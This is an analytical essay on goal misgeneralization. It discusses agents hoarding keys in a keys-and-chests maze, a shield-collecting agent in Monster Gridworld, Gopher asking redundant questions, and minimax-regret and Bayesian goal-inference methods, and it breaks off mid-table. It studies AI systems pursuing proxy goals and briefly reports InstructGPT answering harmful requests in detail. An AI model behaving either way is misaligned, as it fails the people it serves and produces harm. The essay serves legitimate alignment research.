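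Offering surplus keys after the last chest is opened raises the same difficulty and two practical ones. In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the episode ends once the agent has opened as many chests as the map allows, so the experimenter would have to change that rule. The experimenter would also have to add new keys at that point, because an agent that collects all the keys first would have left none. The test adds little for an agent without memory, because a map whose last chest has just disappeared looks like one that never had a chest, apart from any keys in the inventory display. An agent with memory is a better subject because it could have registered that no chests remain.

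Penalizing key collection avoids the problem of indifference, because it gives a chest-seeking agent a reason to leave the keys alone. The penalty must be one that the agent already responds to. A frozen policy doesn't observe its reward unless someone builds that into its input, so a reward penalty that the experimenter adds only at test time would have no effect on it. Episodes in the rebuilt game end after 128 steps, so an experimenter could instead place the surplus keys so far away that fetching them forfeits the chest. This isn't ideal either, because the agent's input includes no clock.

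In a fairer design, the agent would learn about the penalty during training. Some squares could be mud, which takes away reward wherever it lies, so that the agent learns to walk around it. On the test maps, mud would surround the surplus keys. If crossing it takes away half the reward of a chest, a single crossing favours the key goal by about 180 to 1 over the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing chests in a noisily rational way, even with γ at 0.999. The experimenter would also need to check that the agent still avoids mud on the test maps when no keys are involved. If it doesn't, it may have lost that skill on the new maps, which would be a capability failure. Psychologists use a related test on rats, in which they make the food worthless and see whether the animal still presses the lever for it.

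An agent with a rigid enough plan could still cross the mud, so the penalty for crossing should rise gradually. An agent that wants chests and compares its options will stop collecting all the keys first once the penalty is high enough. If no penalty changes its behavior, the claim that it is planning for chests has little support, and a key goal or a learned response describes it better. Changing how the keys look would help distinguish those two. If the agent ignores redrawn keys that work as before but still runs to useless pictures of the old ones, it is following the image. But an agent that wants keys and recognizes them badly could do the same, so the experimenter would have to give it some training with the new keys and see whether it then takes efficient routes to them.

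## Keys and chests rebuilt with rare corrective maps

An engineer who can't tell a wrong goal from a bad plan can still try to train out the hoarding by adding maps where hoarding lowers reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game to find out how many such maps an agent needs, and whether it needs fewer if an adversary chooses them.

### The rebuilt game

The agent moves through a 13 by 13 maze in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. Ordinary maps have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing maps have 10 keys and 3 chests. Either way, the agent can open at most three chests. In the original experiment, reward could have fallen because the test maps allowed fewer openings, and this design largely removes that explanation.

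The main variable is α, the share of distinguishing maps in the training mix. It ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100% for comparison. Each agent trains for 400 million steps, twice as many as the original agent, and is then tested on 256 distinguishing maps. Like the original agent, it has no memory. It sees the whole maze as five grids of yes-or-no values, for the walls, itself, the chests, the keys and its inventory. The inventory has its own grid, so a carried key no longer looks like a key in the maze, and the agent has less reason to chase its own inventory.

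### Why near-optimal training permits the proxy goal

Ordinary training draws maps from a fixed mix and raises the average return. In practice, it gets close to the best possible average but doesn't reach it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can get this close while pursuing the proxy goal.

Let V(π; Λ) be the average return of policy π on a mix of maps Λ, judged by the intended goal and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On a non-distinguishing map, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. On a C-distinguishing map, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return. Distinguishing maps make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and the remaining maps are non-distinguishing. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies

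V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_train) − ε

V(π; Λ_deploy) < max V(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

where each maximum is over all policies π′. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. On non-distinguishing maps it loses nothing. On distinguishing maps it can lose at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of the maps are distinguishing and training stops within 2% of the best average, this policy passes. In deployment, where most maps may be distinguishing, it does badly.

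The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily, which the proof doesn't model. The keys-and-chests environment also fits the definitions only roughly, because even with three keys, an agent that values keys may pick them up earlier than is best for opening chests.

### Minimax regret

Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best return possible on the same maps:

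G(π; Λ) = max V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ)

In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the maps on which the agent's regret is largest, and the agent tries to make that worst case as small as possible. Theorem 2 covers any policy that comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst case. For every such policy,

V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

An agent that sees the whole map could in principle play every map optimally, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on any mix of maps, including the one it meets in deployment. This bound doesn't depend on the share α. Suppose pursuing the proxy loses half the possible return on each distinguishing map. If 1% of training maps are distinguishing, the average loss is only 0.005, which ordinary training could easily leave uncorrected. The adversary would choose only those maps, raising the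 average loss to 0.5.

The guarantee is weaker for an agent that sees only part of the maze, because even an agent that plays as well as possible will sometimes choose wrongly, so some regret is unavoidable. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out that once an agent reaches its regret bound on all maps, the adversary samples only maps where regret can't fall further. Learning then stalls, even if the agent could still improve on other maps. This would matter for the version of the game where the agent sees only the squares around it.

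Minimax regret appeals to engineers because nobody has to name the proxy goal or recognize a map that distinguishes it from the intended goal. But the training process must be able to produce such maps, and the reward on them must be correct.

### How many corrective maps it takes

With ordinary training, agents kept hoarding keys until about 10% of the maps were distinguishing. They did well on the ordinary maps throughout, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify the failure as goal misgeneralization.

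The threshold is a poor guide to whether an agent has mistaken a means for an end. Keys are useful, so training has to discourage surplus keys without discouraging the first three, which might explain the high threshold. But the threshold was also about 10% in a second game, in which a mouse learns to run to the corner where the cheese usually lies, and the corner isn't a means to anything. In a third game, with a dish as the proxy for cheese, about 1% was enough.

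More training helped a little. In the dish game, when 0.1% of the maps were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With even fewer such maps, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

The researchers tried two regret-based methods. PLR⊥ stores the 4,096 maps on which the agent's regret appears highest and trains the agent only on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored maps, such as moving a wall or a key, and keeps the edited maps with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits never changed the number of keys or chests, so ACCEL could vary a distinguishing map but couldn't create one from an ordinary map.

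Both methods require the best possible return on each map. The researchers first computed it exactly. With three keys and ten chests, there are 6 orders in which to take the keys, 720 ways to choose and order three chests, and 5 ways to interleave the two without reaching a chest before having a key for it. That makes 21,600 sequences, few enough for a computer to check them all. With exact regret, ACCEL prevented the failure at every positive share of corrective maps tested, down to 1 map in 100,000.

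Such a calculation is rarely possible outside a toy game, so the researchers also estimated the best possible return on each map as the highest return any run had achieved there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests.

When the mix contained no distinguishing maps, neither method could find any to store. The researchers then gave ACCEL an edit that, with equal probability, gave a map either many keys and few chests or the reverse. With this edit, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing maps, whether regret was exact or estimated. However, someone had to write that edit, which is much easier if they already know that the ratio of keys to chests is what matters.

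### Why regret is hard to estimate here

The estimate is the agent's best return so far minus its latest average return, so it works only if the agent sometimes does well. A distinguishing map has three chests scattered among ten keys, and an agent that hoards keys is unlikely to open all three chests by luck.

Suppose a hoarder opens one chest every time it plays a certain distinguishing map. Its best and latest returns are both about 1, so its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is about 2. On an ordinary map full of chests, the same agent opens three on a good run and 2.5 on average, so its estimated regret is 0.5. The adversary therefore keeps the ordinary map and discards the one that would have corrected the agent. The estimate in effect favors maps where the agent's returns vary, but an agent that has settled on either keys as its goal or a keys-first plan performs consistently.

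In keys and chests, the adversary using estimated regret did not pick distinguishing maps more often than they occurred in the mix. ACCEL may have been affected more than PLR⊥ because it makes further copies of the maps it wrongly favours. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same two errors more generally, warning that poor estimates can lead training to overemphasize tasks where an agent fails through randomness and overlook tasks that would teach it something.

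*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar problem and a possible remedy in a related maze game. Agents trained on random mazes with a key and a locked door, but only a few mazes required them to fetch the key. When a replay method chose maps using either of two older regret estimates, the agents did extremely poorly on test maps that required the key. With a new estimate, the same method did better than every other existing method tested.

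The new estimate uses the critic. Let V(s) be the return that the current policy can expect from situation s. If the agent reaches situation sₙ after n steps, the best possible return must be at least what it has earned so far plus what it can expect from there. In a deterministic game with an accurate critic, this gives

regret ≥ max over n of [discounted rewards in the first n steps + γⁿ·V(sₙ)] − V(s₀)

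The agent therefore doesn't have to succeed for a map to score highly. It is enough that its prospects improved at some point and it then wasted them. (A map that the agent has never solved scores zero, since it may be impossible.)

Mead and colleagues did not test this on keys and chests, where the result would probably depend on what the critic had learned. A critic trained on ordinary maps would predict a chest soon after each key. On a distinguishing map, its forecast would rise as the agent gathered keys and fall when no chests followed, which would flag the map. A critic that had learned to predict hoarding would forecast a low return from the start, so the map could go unflagged.

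### What the number of keys carried reveals

To confirm that the agents were pursuing the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the average number of keys carried as a stand-in for the goal they had found hard to define. Across the training mixes, agents that carried more keys earned less reward.

A keys-first plan also raises the average. A hypothetical distinguishing map illustrates by how much. Every key or chest in it is 5 steps from the last object the agent visited, and the episode ends when the agent has opened three chests or after 128 steps.

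| Agent | Length of episode | Average keys carried | Return (γ = 0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between keys and chests | 30 steps | 0.5 | 2.94 |
| Takes all ten keys, then opens the chests | 65 steps | 5.5 | 2.83 |
| Takes all ten keys and ignores the chests | 128 steps | 7.9 | 0 |

The second and third agents both carry far more than three keys. Their averages differ, but if walls cut off three of the keys, the third agent's average falls to 5.9, almost the same as the second's.

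The return separates them much better. Gathering every key first loses only about 4% of the best return, as long as the agent finishes in time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the hoarders' return as low, and the agents trained only on distinguishing maps provide a good comparison. A large gap is hard to explain by a keys-first plan carried out well, but a badly executed one could produce it, for instance if the agent spends so long on awkward keys that the episode ends before it reaches the chests. Recording each episode's length and the number of chests opened after the last key would help separate these cases.

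### What the corrective maps correct

Training responds to lost reward, whatever caused the loss, so an agent that stops hoarding after training on distinguishing maps doesn't show that training corrected its goal. In the example, the agent that ignores chests loses 2.94 reward on each distinguishing map, while the agent with the keys-first plan loses 0.12. Correcting the first agent would therefore recover about 25 times as much reward on each of these maps as correcting the second.

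This makes it more likely that a successful cure removed an error that greatly reduced the return, such as ignoring the chests. A keys-first plan that loses only 4% could survive the same training. Even Theorem 2 allows such a plan whenever ε is at least that large, because it guarantees only a good return, which an agent can earn without having chests as its terminal goal.

It is also unclear what an agent that no longer hoards keys has learned to do instead. On every map of either kind in this experiment, the agent can open at most three chests. It could therefore do well on all of them by following the rule "three keys are enough", without comparing its keys with the chests that remain. A map with ten keys and two chests would distinguish these strategies. An agent that compares the two numbers would stop at two keys, while one that follows the rule would take a useless third.

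The agents trained only on distinguishing maps give some reason to suspect narrow rules of this kind. They did well when keys were plentiful, but their return fell on ordinary maps, where keys were scarce. They had never needed to search for a key in training, so the drop could be a capability failure, or they may have learned to head for chests and give too little weight to keys. Either way, training on maps that punish hoarding was not enough to produce an agent that opens chests well at every ratio of keys to chests.

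### What earlier training leaves behind

Corrective maps might also be added only in a second stage of training, when the agent already hoards. The first stage can then still affect the agent's later goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this effect in agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on two objects in succession, with 3 million steps per stage. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that it had never seen in training.

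Each agent's choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a single score per agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the agent came to value red more and never valued crosses as much as an agent trained only on the red cross did.

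The paper explains these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a target. In a simplified version, suppose the target is 2 and all features start at 0. Training on the red diamond brings red and diamond to 1 each. The red cross is then worth 1, so training on it in the second stage adds only 0.5 each to red and cross. Red ends at 1.5, cross at 0.5 and diamond at 1. If the agent had trained on the red cross first, cross would have ended at 1 and diamond at 0.5.

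The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. It predicted the agents' choices much better than a version that used only the last stage of training, but only slightly better than one that ignored the order of the stages. So earlier training matters a good deal, but the order of the stages seems to matter less. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence, with a single type of network and at most two stages, and none of their objects was a means of obtaining another.

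The last of these limits matters most for keys. In the basic two-stage runs, the old goal was absent from the second-stage mazes, so the agent never lost anything by pursuing it. On a corrective map, surplus keys are present and fetching them wastes time. This more closely resembles a further 190 runs in which some mazes contained a worthless distractor. In the model, training with a distractor lowers the distractor's value. But the agent still needs three keys on every corrective map, so training can't simply lower the value of keys and has to teach the agent when to stop collecting them. An attraction to keys could survive wherever the agent loses nothing by acting on it.

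An experimenter could look for this by retraining a hoarder on a mix with plenty of distinguishing maps and comparing it with an agent trained on the same mix from the start. Both might open chests equally well, but if the former hoarder still picked up more surplus keys a step or two off its route, its first stage of training would still be affecting its behavior. The cause could be either a liking for keys or a habit of gathering them first. Making those keys harder to reach, as in the test with mud, would help distinguish between these explanations.

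## Shields without monsters and questions without unknowns

A key stops being useful when there are no chests left to open. Shah and colleagues describe two more cases in which a system keeps pursuing a means after it stops being useful, one in a grid game and one in a language model. In both cases it is easy to tell when this happens. Shields stop helping once the last monster is gone, and asking questions stops helping when a sum contains only numbers.

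### Monster Gridworld

The agent moves around a fully visible two-dimensional grid and earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Monsters chase it, and it loses 1 point if one catches it without a shield. If it has picked up a shield, it loses nothing, and the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields are therefore useful only while monsters remain, so a good agent should switch from collecting shields to collecting apples partway through an episode.

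The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, another on 100 and a third on 200, then tested each for 200 steps. The 200-step agent is the control. Its test is the same length as its training episodes, so any useless shields it picks up are ordinary mistakes.

The two agents differ mainly in what they do after the monsters are gone. In the videos that Shah and colleagues posted, the 25-step agent keeps collecting many extra shields and never switches completely to apples. The 100-step agent also gathers shields early on, but switches almost exclusively to apples once the monsters are gone. These descriptions accompany hand-picked clips, though the researchers also posted randomly selected ones. The paper plots shields and apples as curves and gives no totals.

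### A spectrum from "always" to "while monsters remain"

Shah and colleagues place the goals an agent might learn on a spectrum. At one end, the agent always prefers shields to apples. At the other, it prefers shields only while monsters remain. The 25-step agent falls in between.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the last monster always disappears at step 24. The 25-step agent then gets one monster-free step per training episode, the 100-step agent gets 76 and the 200-step agent gets 176. An agent can collect an apple in a single step only if it is next to one, so a 25-step agent that never learned to switch would lose almost no reward in training. In practice, the monsters would sometimes disappear earlier, giving the agent a weak incentive to collect apples. That may be enough to move it away from the "always" end, but not all the way to the other end.

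An in-between result can also arise in several ways. The agent may value a shield less once the monsters are gone, but still value it. It may switch completely on some maps and not at all on others, or it may go to whichever object is nearer. Curves averaged over many episodes would look much alike in all three cases. Offering the agent a shield and an apple at equal distances, with and without a monster on the map, would distinguish these cases better.

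Even the better end of the spectrum isn't quite right. An agent with three shields and two monsters left has no use for a fourth shield, although monsters remain. For an agent that cares only about points,

value of one more shield ≈ γᵈ·L if s < m, and 0 if s ≥ m

where s is the number of shields it holds, m is the number of monsters left, d is the number of steps until the shield would be used, and L is the loss the shield prevents. This has the same form as the value of a surplus key. L is at least 1, and could be larger if a monster that catches an unprotected agent survives to catch it again, as the rules seem to imply.

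Both ends of the spectrum are also rules about means, since the points come from apples and from not being caught. Someone who reserves "goal" for terminal goals could therefore call the spectrum a range of plans, from poor to nearly right.

### A subgoal with a missing condition

That second description suggests a planning error. A means usually comes with a condition. For example, an agent should get a shield if a monster could still catch it unprotected. If the condition nearly always holds in training, the agent can drop it, or never learn it, with almost no loss. The agent may then have the intended terminal goal and a subgoal that is right for most situations, but no way to tell when to stop pursuing the subgoal.

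| Case | End | Means | Condition that makes the means useful | How often it held beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Pick up a key | More chests remain than keys held | Nearly always |
| Monster Gridworld, 25 steps | Collect apples without being caught | Pick up a shield | More monsters remain than shields held | Probably most of the time |
| Gopher's arithmetic | Give the value of an expression | Ask a question | The expression contains an unknown | Always |

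The other explanation is that the agent has come to value shields for their own sake. The intermediate result fits both explanations, because the agent could have only partly learned when shields are useful, or it could value shields only weakly.

Collecting useless shields is at least better evidence than collecting surplus keys, because the agent loses more by it. A surplus key delays a chest slightly, but a surplus shield takes up steps the agent could have spent collecting apples. If there are enough apples left to supply one every 5 steps, a 3-step detour for a shield loses 0.6 points. Under the logistic choice rule used above for the key collector, again with a sharpness of 10, an agent that wanted only points and made random mistakes would take that detour about once in 400 opportunities. Random mistakes are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a missing condition is still possible,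 since it would produce the same detour every time.

In a more charitable version of the planning error, the agent may be treating shields as insurance in case monsters come back. Every training episode began with monsters, and the agent had little experience of long quiet periods. But even a cautious agent would need only so many shields, and what the researchers call a "high number of extra shields" looks like more than that. An experimenter could check by counting how many shields the agent gathers before it stops.

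Shields allow one test that keys don't. Being caught uses up a shield, so an agent that wants to *have* shields should run from monsters even when it is protected. An agent that wants shields for protection has no reason to run while it has one, since being caught would remove a monster and lose the agent no points. The test would need slower monsters, because those in the final game are faster than the agent and running away is largely futile. It would also miss an agent that likes picking up shields but doesn't care about keeping them.

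A planner that could predict what a shield does would supply the missing condition on its own, but that ability would not stop an agent that wanted the shield anyway.

### "What's 6?"

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the other case, which involves Gopher, a DeepMind language model now several generations old. The task was to evaluate simple expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the value of each unknown. The researchers used few-shot learning, in which the model sees worked examples in its prompt and continues the pattern, with no change to its weights. All ten examples had exactly two unknowns.

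The researchers then gave Gopher expressions with zero, one or three unknowns. It handled those with one or three correctly. When there were none, it always asked at least one redundant question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The paper gives no probabilities for these replies.

The results for one and three unknowns narrow down what Gopher had picked up from the prompt. The table shows how many questions each of three simple rules would produce.

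| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about each unknown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask about each unknown, and at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| What Gopher did | At least 1 | 1 | (examples) | 3 |

Only the last rule fits. Gopher distinguished numbers from letters well enough that, when an expression contained letters, it asked only about the letters. It hadn't learned what to do when there was nothing to ask, and the prompt contained no example of that case. Expressions with one or three unknowns don't test that case either, because the correct reply to them also begins with a question.

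Rohin Shah later recalled that the team behind the experiment wondered whether a model doing a task that required information would learn to value gathering it for its own sake. But "What's 6?" gathers no information, and a system that wanted information would ask about something it didn't know. If Gopher valued anything here, it was asking questions. Similarly, the key collector that chased its inventory icons was after something other than usable keys.

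A missing condition fits better, and so does the simpler explanation that Gopher was copying a format. In all ten examples, the first reply to a new expression was a question. A learner that only counted would, by Laplace's rule of succession, expect another question with probability (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. It would then need something to follow "What's", and 6 was available. Nothing in the prompt penalised a redundant question, and Gopher went on to give an answer anyway, so the error had little effect. Like detours that barely delay opening a chest, such errors are poor evidence about what a system values.

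### Do recent models still ask?

No one appears to have published a rerun of the Gopher prompt on a current model. The experiment would be quick and worth running with one change at a time: an instruction to ask only when necessary, a stated penalty for each question, or a single example with no unknowns.

The closest recent work measures whether models ask users for clarification, which is a less precisely defined problem. *When and What to Ask* (2026) defines a redundant questioning rate as the share of conversations in which a model asks at least one unnecessary question after it has all the information it needs. Gopher would score 100% on expressions without unknowns, because it has all the information it needs from the start.

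Some current models ask too many questions and others too few. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from office, coding and tool-use tasks and let agents question a simulated user. They found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and Gemini models too little. Still, on one set of tool-use tasks with a single piece of information missing, the option to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 44.7% to 68.4%. In plain question answering, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports the opposite of Gopher's habit. Models answered directly more than 95% of the time in most settings, and when given relevant documents, most almost never asked for clarification when a question was unambiguous.

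Redundant questions still occur, though. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) lists several kinds, including one in which a model correctly works out what the user wants and then asks "is this what you mean?" As with "What's 6?", the model already has the answer, although here it could have been wrong. These models have also had extensive training in conversation, so their habits may come from that training and have little to do with the examples in a prompt.

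### Applying the capability criterion

One reader of the researchers' forum post objected that such examples look like failures of capability. On this view, an agent that can't adapt to changes in its environment will of course do badly, and Gopher's question is faulty pattern-matching by a system that the word "goal" doesn't fit well.

Shah and colleagues' definition can settle this in principle, because under it a system is capable of a task if a little tuning would get it to do the task well. They report no such tuning for either case, but both systems would probably qualify. The 25-step agent already collects apples, so brief training on longer episodes should teach it to collect more of them. The 100-step agent's success supports this only indirectly, because that agent had long episodes throughout its training. For Gopher, rewording the prompt counts as tuning, and one example with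 no unknowns might well have been enough.

Gopher could do the arithmetic, but the intended task also included judging whether a question was needed, which is a separate skill that the test should measure. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, gave models problems with one necessary fact missing, including school mathematics problems, and found that they had difficulty picking the right question even when they could solve the complete version. Recognizing that 6 is not an unknown is much easier than that, so the finding is a reason to run the test but only weak evidence that Gopher would fail it.

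If both systems pass, that answers the reader's objection, at least by the paper's definition. But as with the key collector, a pass would not show whether the tuning weakened a wrong goal or supplied a missing condition.

The researcher could learn more from tuning the 25-step agent on maps without monsters by also watching how it behaves around monsters as the tuning goes on. If the agent gives shields a single value, the tuning should lower that value everywhere, and for a while the agent should neglect shields it still needs. If the tuning adds a condition instead, behaviour around monsters should hardly change. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because a network could learn to value shields only in certain surroundings, but a temporary neglect of useful shields would be hard to explain if the tuning had only added a condition.

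The distinction is harder to apply to Gopher. Its weights never changed, so whatever it was pursuing in that conversation came from its earlier training combined with ten examples, and an eleventh example would probably have changed it. A goal that one more line of text can remove is terminal only in a weak sense. We can describe the behaviour just as well, and with fewer assumptions, as a pattern with a missing case.

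### How much coaxing the examples took

Both cases are demonstrations, and in the forum thread *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, Maximilian Kaufmann asked whether the team's results had taken much "coaxing". Rohin Shah answered from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong.

The arithmetic case worked immediately, but Monster Gridworld took quite a bit of adjustment. From the beginning, the team wanted to show an agent that needs shields in training and keeps collecting them when it should be collecting apples. In one early version, the agent learned to avoid the monsters by running around the grid and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. In another, the agent moved almost at random. Shah thought the apples and shields might have been so densely packed that planning a route helped little, in which case the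 team had probably fixed it by using fewer objects or a larger grid.

Spreading the objects out made the agent competent, which is a precondition for goal misgeneralization. Speeding up the monsters removed running away as an alternative to shields, so the agent had more reason to pursue shields for their own sake. This suggests that when training offers no alternative to a means, an agent is most likely to keep pursuing it after it stops being useful. Keys and chests also offers no alternative, since only a key opens a chest.

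Other attempts failed. The team wanted a version of the shield game in which the agent never stops learning, but the agent usually didn't even learn to collect shields. They eventually removed the shields and built a simpler game about cutting down trees too fast. They also guessed that a model that had learned to summarize news might invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour was odd in too many ways to count as competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Shah mentions "lots of other things" that never became good enough for the paper.

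The published cases show that this kind of failure can happen, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it does. Nobody knows how many set-ups the team tried, and it dropped those in which the agent was incompetent, found another means or pursued nothing recognizable. The two examples that appeared without deliberate effort to produce them are better evidence that such failures arise unprompted. In one, an agent follows its partner between coloured spheres. In the other, OpenAI's InstructGPT gave detailed answers to harmful requests. This second example may not belong in the category, because InstructGPT's trainers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so those answers might have earned high reward.

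Another reader of the thread concluded that failures of this kind occur in odd circumstances and aren't the default. A co-author of the paper agreed about the systems of the time, but not about future ones, which would be more general and competent. The co-author's argument is reasonable, since a system has to be competent in a new situation before it can competently pursue the wrong thing there. But a more competent system could also notice that the monsters have gone.

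Training agents across a range of set-ups and reporting every result, as Brown and Young did with their coloured shapes, would give a better estimate. Their agents chose consistently, which suggests that coherent behaviour in new situations may be fairly common, at least in small mazes. For shields, one could vary the length of the training episodes between 25 and 100 steps, vary the monsters' speed, and record how often the agent fails to switch. *jaxgmg*, an open-source collection of environments for studying goal misgeneralization, already includes a "Monster World", though its documentation gives no training results for it.

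## Inferring the goal behind a failed plan: Doors, Keys and Gems

In the cases so far, people watched an agent and proposed a goal that seemed to fit. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) turns this judgement into a calculation that can find the right goal even when the agent wastes a key and fails.

The main example is a maze game called Doors, Keys and Gems. The agent wants one of three coloured gems, which may lie behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so an agent that uses a key on the wrong door may never reach its gem. In one episode, the agent picks up a key, ignores two others at the bottom of the maze and unlocks the first of the doors blocking the blue gem. It has no key for the next door and is stuck. An observer who assumes that agents plan well would conclude that the agent never wanted the blue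 gem.

### An agent that plans a little, acts and plans again

The calculation requires a model of how an agent with a given goal would behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume the agent makes its mistakes while planning and then follows its plan exactly.

The agent first draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it may explore before it has to act. In most of the experiments this averages 38. It then searches with a noisy version of A*, a standard method that always explores the most promising state next. Each state s gets an estimated total cost for reaching the goal g,

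f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

where c is the number of steps needed to get to s and h is a guess at the distance from there to the gem. The noisy version picks the next state at random, with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). Here γ is the amount of search noise, not the discount factor. When the budget runs out, the agent walks to the last state it explored, and it plans again once it arrives or if something unexpected happens.

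The model produces wasted keys because the guess h ignores locked doors. Suppose the agent holds one key and the blue gem is 12 squares away, behind two doors. A state just past the first door, 6 steps on, has f = 6 + 6 = 12. Going back 5 squares for another key gives f = 5 + 17 = 22, so the search explores the states near the door first. With enough budget, it finds that the second door blocks the way and then explores going back for another key. If the budget runs out before that, the agent uses its key on the first door. A bigger budget makes the mistake less likely in this model, as we would expect if the mistake is a planning error.

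### Weighing the hypotheses

The observer runs this model many times in parallel, using an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). Each run, or particle, combines a guess about the gem with a guess about the current plan. For the failed plans, the observer used 30 particles per gem.

After each move, SIPS extends any plan that has run out and compares each particle's predicted state with the observed one. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the observed state, allowing for a little observation error. With the published settings, a particle whose predicted position is one square off has its weight reduced by a factor of about 3,000 relative to one that is exactly right. The probability that a gem is the goal is its particles' share of the total weight. If all particles had equal weight before the move, and 20 of the blue gem's particles, 3 of the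 yellow's and 1 of the red's predicted a turn towards the door, the blue gem's probability after that turn is about 20/24, or 83%.

When a few particles hold most of the weight, SIPS resamples them, copying the heavy ones and dropping the light ones. It may also bring back a gem it had discarded as a possible goal, or revise a plan from around the point where it diverged from the agent's path.

This procedure doesn't require the gem to remain within reach. The blue particles predicted that the agent might use its key on the first door, so they keep their weight after the agent gets stuck.

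### Comparison with other methods and with people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent knows the best route to its goal but sometimes takes a wrong step. In the failed episode, that method favoured the red gem even after the agent had spent its key on the way to the blue one. In a third method, plan recognition as planning, a plan's probability falls exponentially with how much longer it is than the best plan. This method assumes that every gem stays reachable, and it gave all three the same probability once the agent was stuck.

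In a pilot study, people judged the agent's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The correlation with average human judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning. The sample was small, with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement. A follow-up, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, used 16 new paths and 18 participants and found a correlation of 0.87. People recognized the goal as soon as the agent unlocked the first door, although they could see that the agent would fail.

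SIPS is less impressive on overall accuracy. Three quarters of the way along inefficient paths in the key game, it ranked the true gem first in 70% of cases, even though the paths came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. Plan recognition as planning reached 83%, but needed several times as much computing time per step. On paths from five people, whose planning method was unknown, the figure for SIPS was 79%. So its advantage is mainly on irreversible failures, and the evidence for that is a few worked examples and the comparison with people.

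Knowing how the agent plans is a demanding requirement, and it was one of the reviewers' main concerns, according to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (2020). It would be a greater concern for the key collector, because nobody knows whether its network plans at all.

### A short list of goals

SIPS also depends on a list of candidate goals that the researchers wrote in advance. In the key game, the list contains only three gems, so picking up a key can only count as a step towards a gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their goals form a finite set and that they treat every goal as final, although real goals are often means to others.

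The follow-up study models mistaken goals, but leaves them out of this game on the grounds that the game's goals are too simple. In the study's other game, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and a mistaken goal is a misspelling such as "paer" for "pear". Wanting keys instead of gems would be a different sort of mistake, since a key is a means to a gem, not a garbled version of one.

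Later work has lengthened the list of possible goals without quite removing this limit. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) lets the goal in the block game be any English word of three to eight letters. Its model guesses words from the letters already stacked and discards any guess that would make the agent's moves wasteful. It matched people's guesses slightly better than a model that weighed every possible word (an overlap of 0.35 against 0.31, compared with 0.44 between different groups of people). Some scenarios were "garden paths", in which the first moves suggest one word but turn out to be only steps towards another. Even in these, a partial word is always a step towards a whole one. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with the judgements of 60 people, but each of its goal questions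 offers only two possible end states.

### Adding "hold keys" to the list

Suppose a map has three keys, a red gem in the open, and a yellow gem and a blue gem, each behind its own locked door. The agent may want one of the gems, or it may have a fourth goal, holding as many keys as possible. An observer considers all four goals equally likely at the start. The agent fetches one key, then either unlocks the blue gem's door or fetches the other two keys, though no gem requires more than one. The table gives invented probabilities for each step.

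| Goal | Fetches the first key | Then unlocks the blue gem's door | Or fetches two more keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red gem | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
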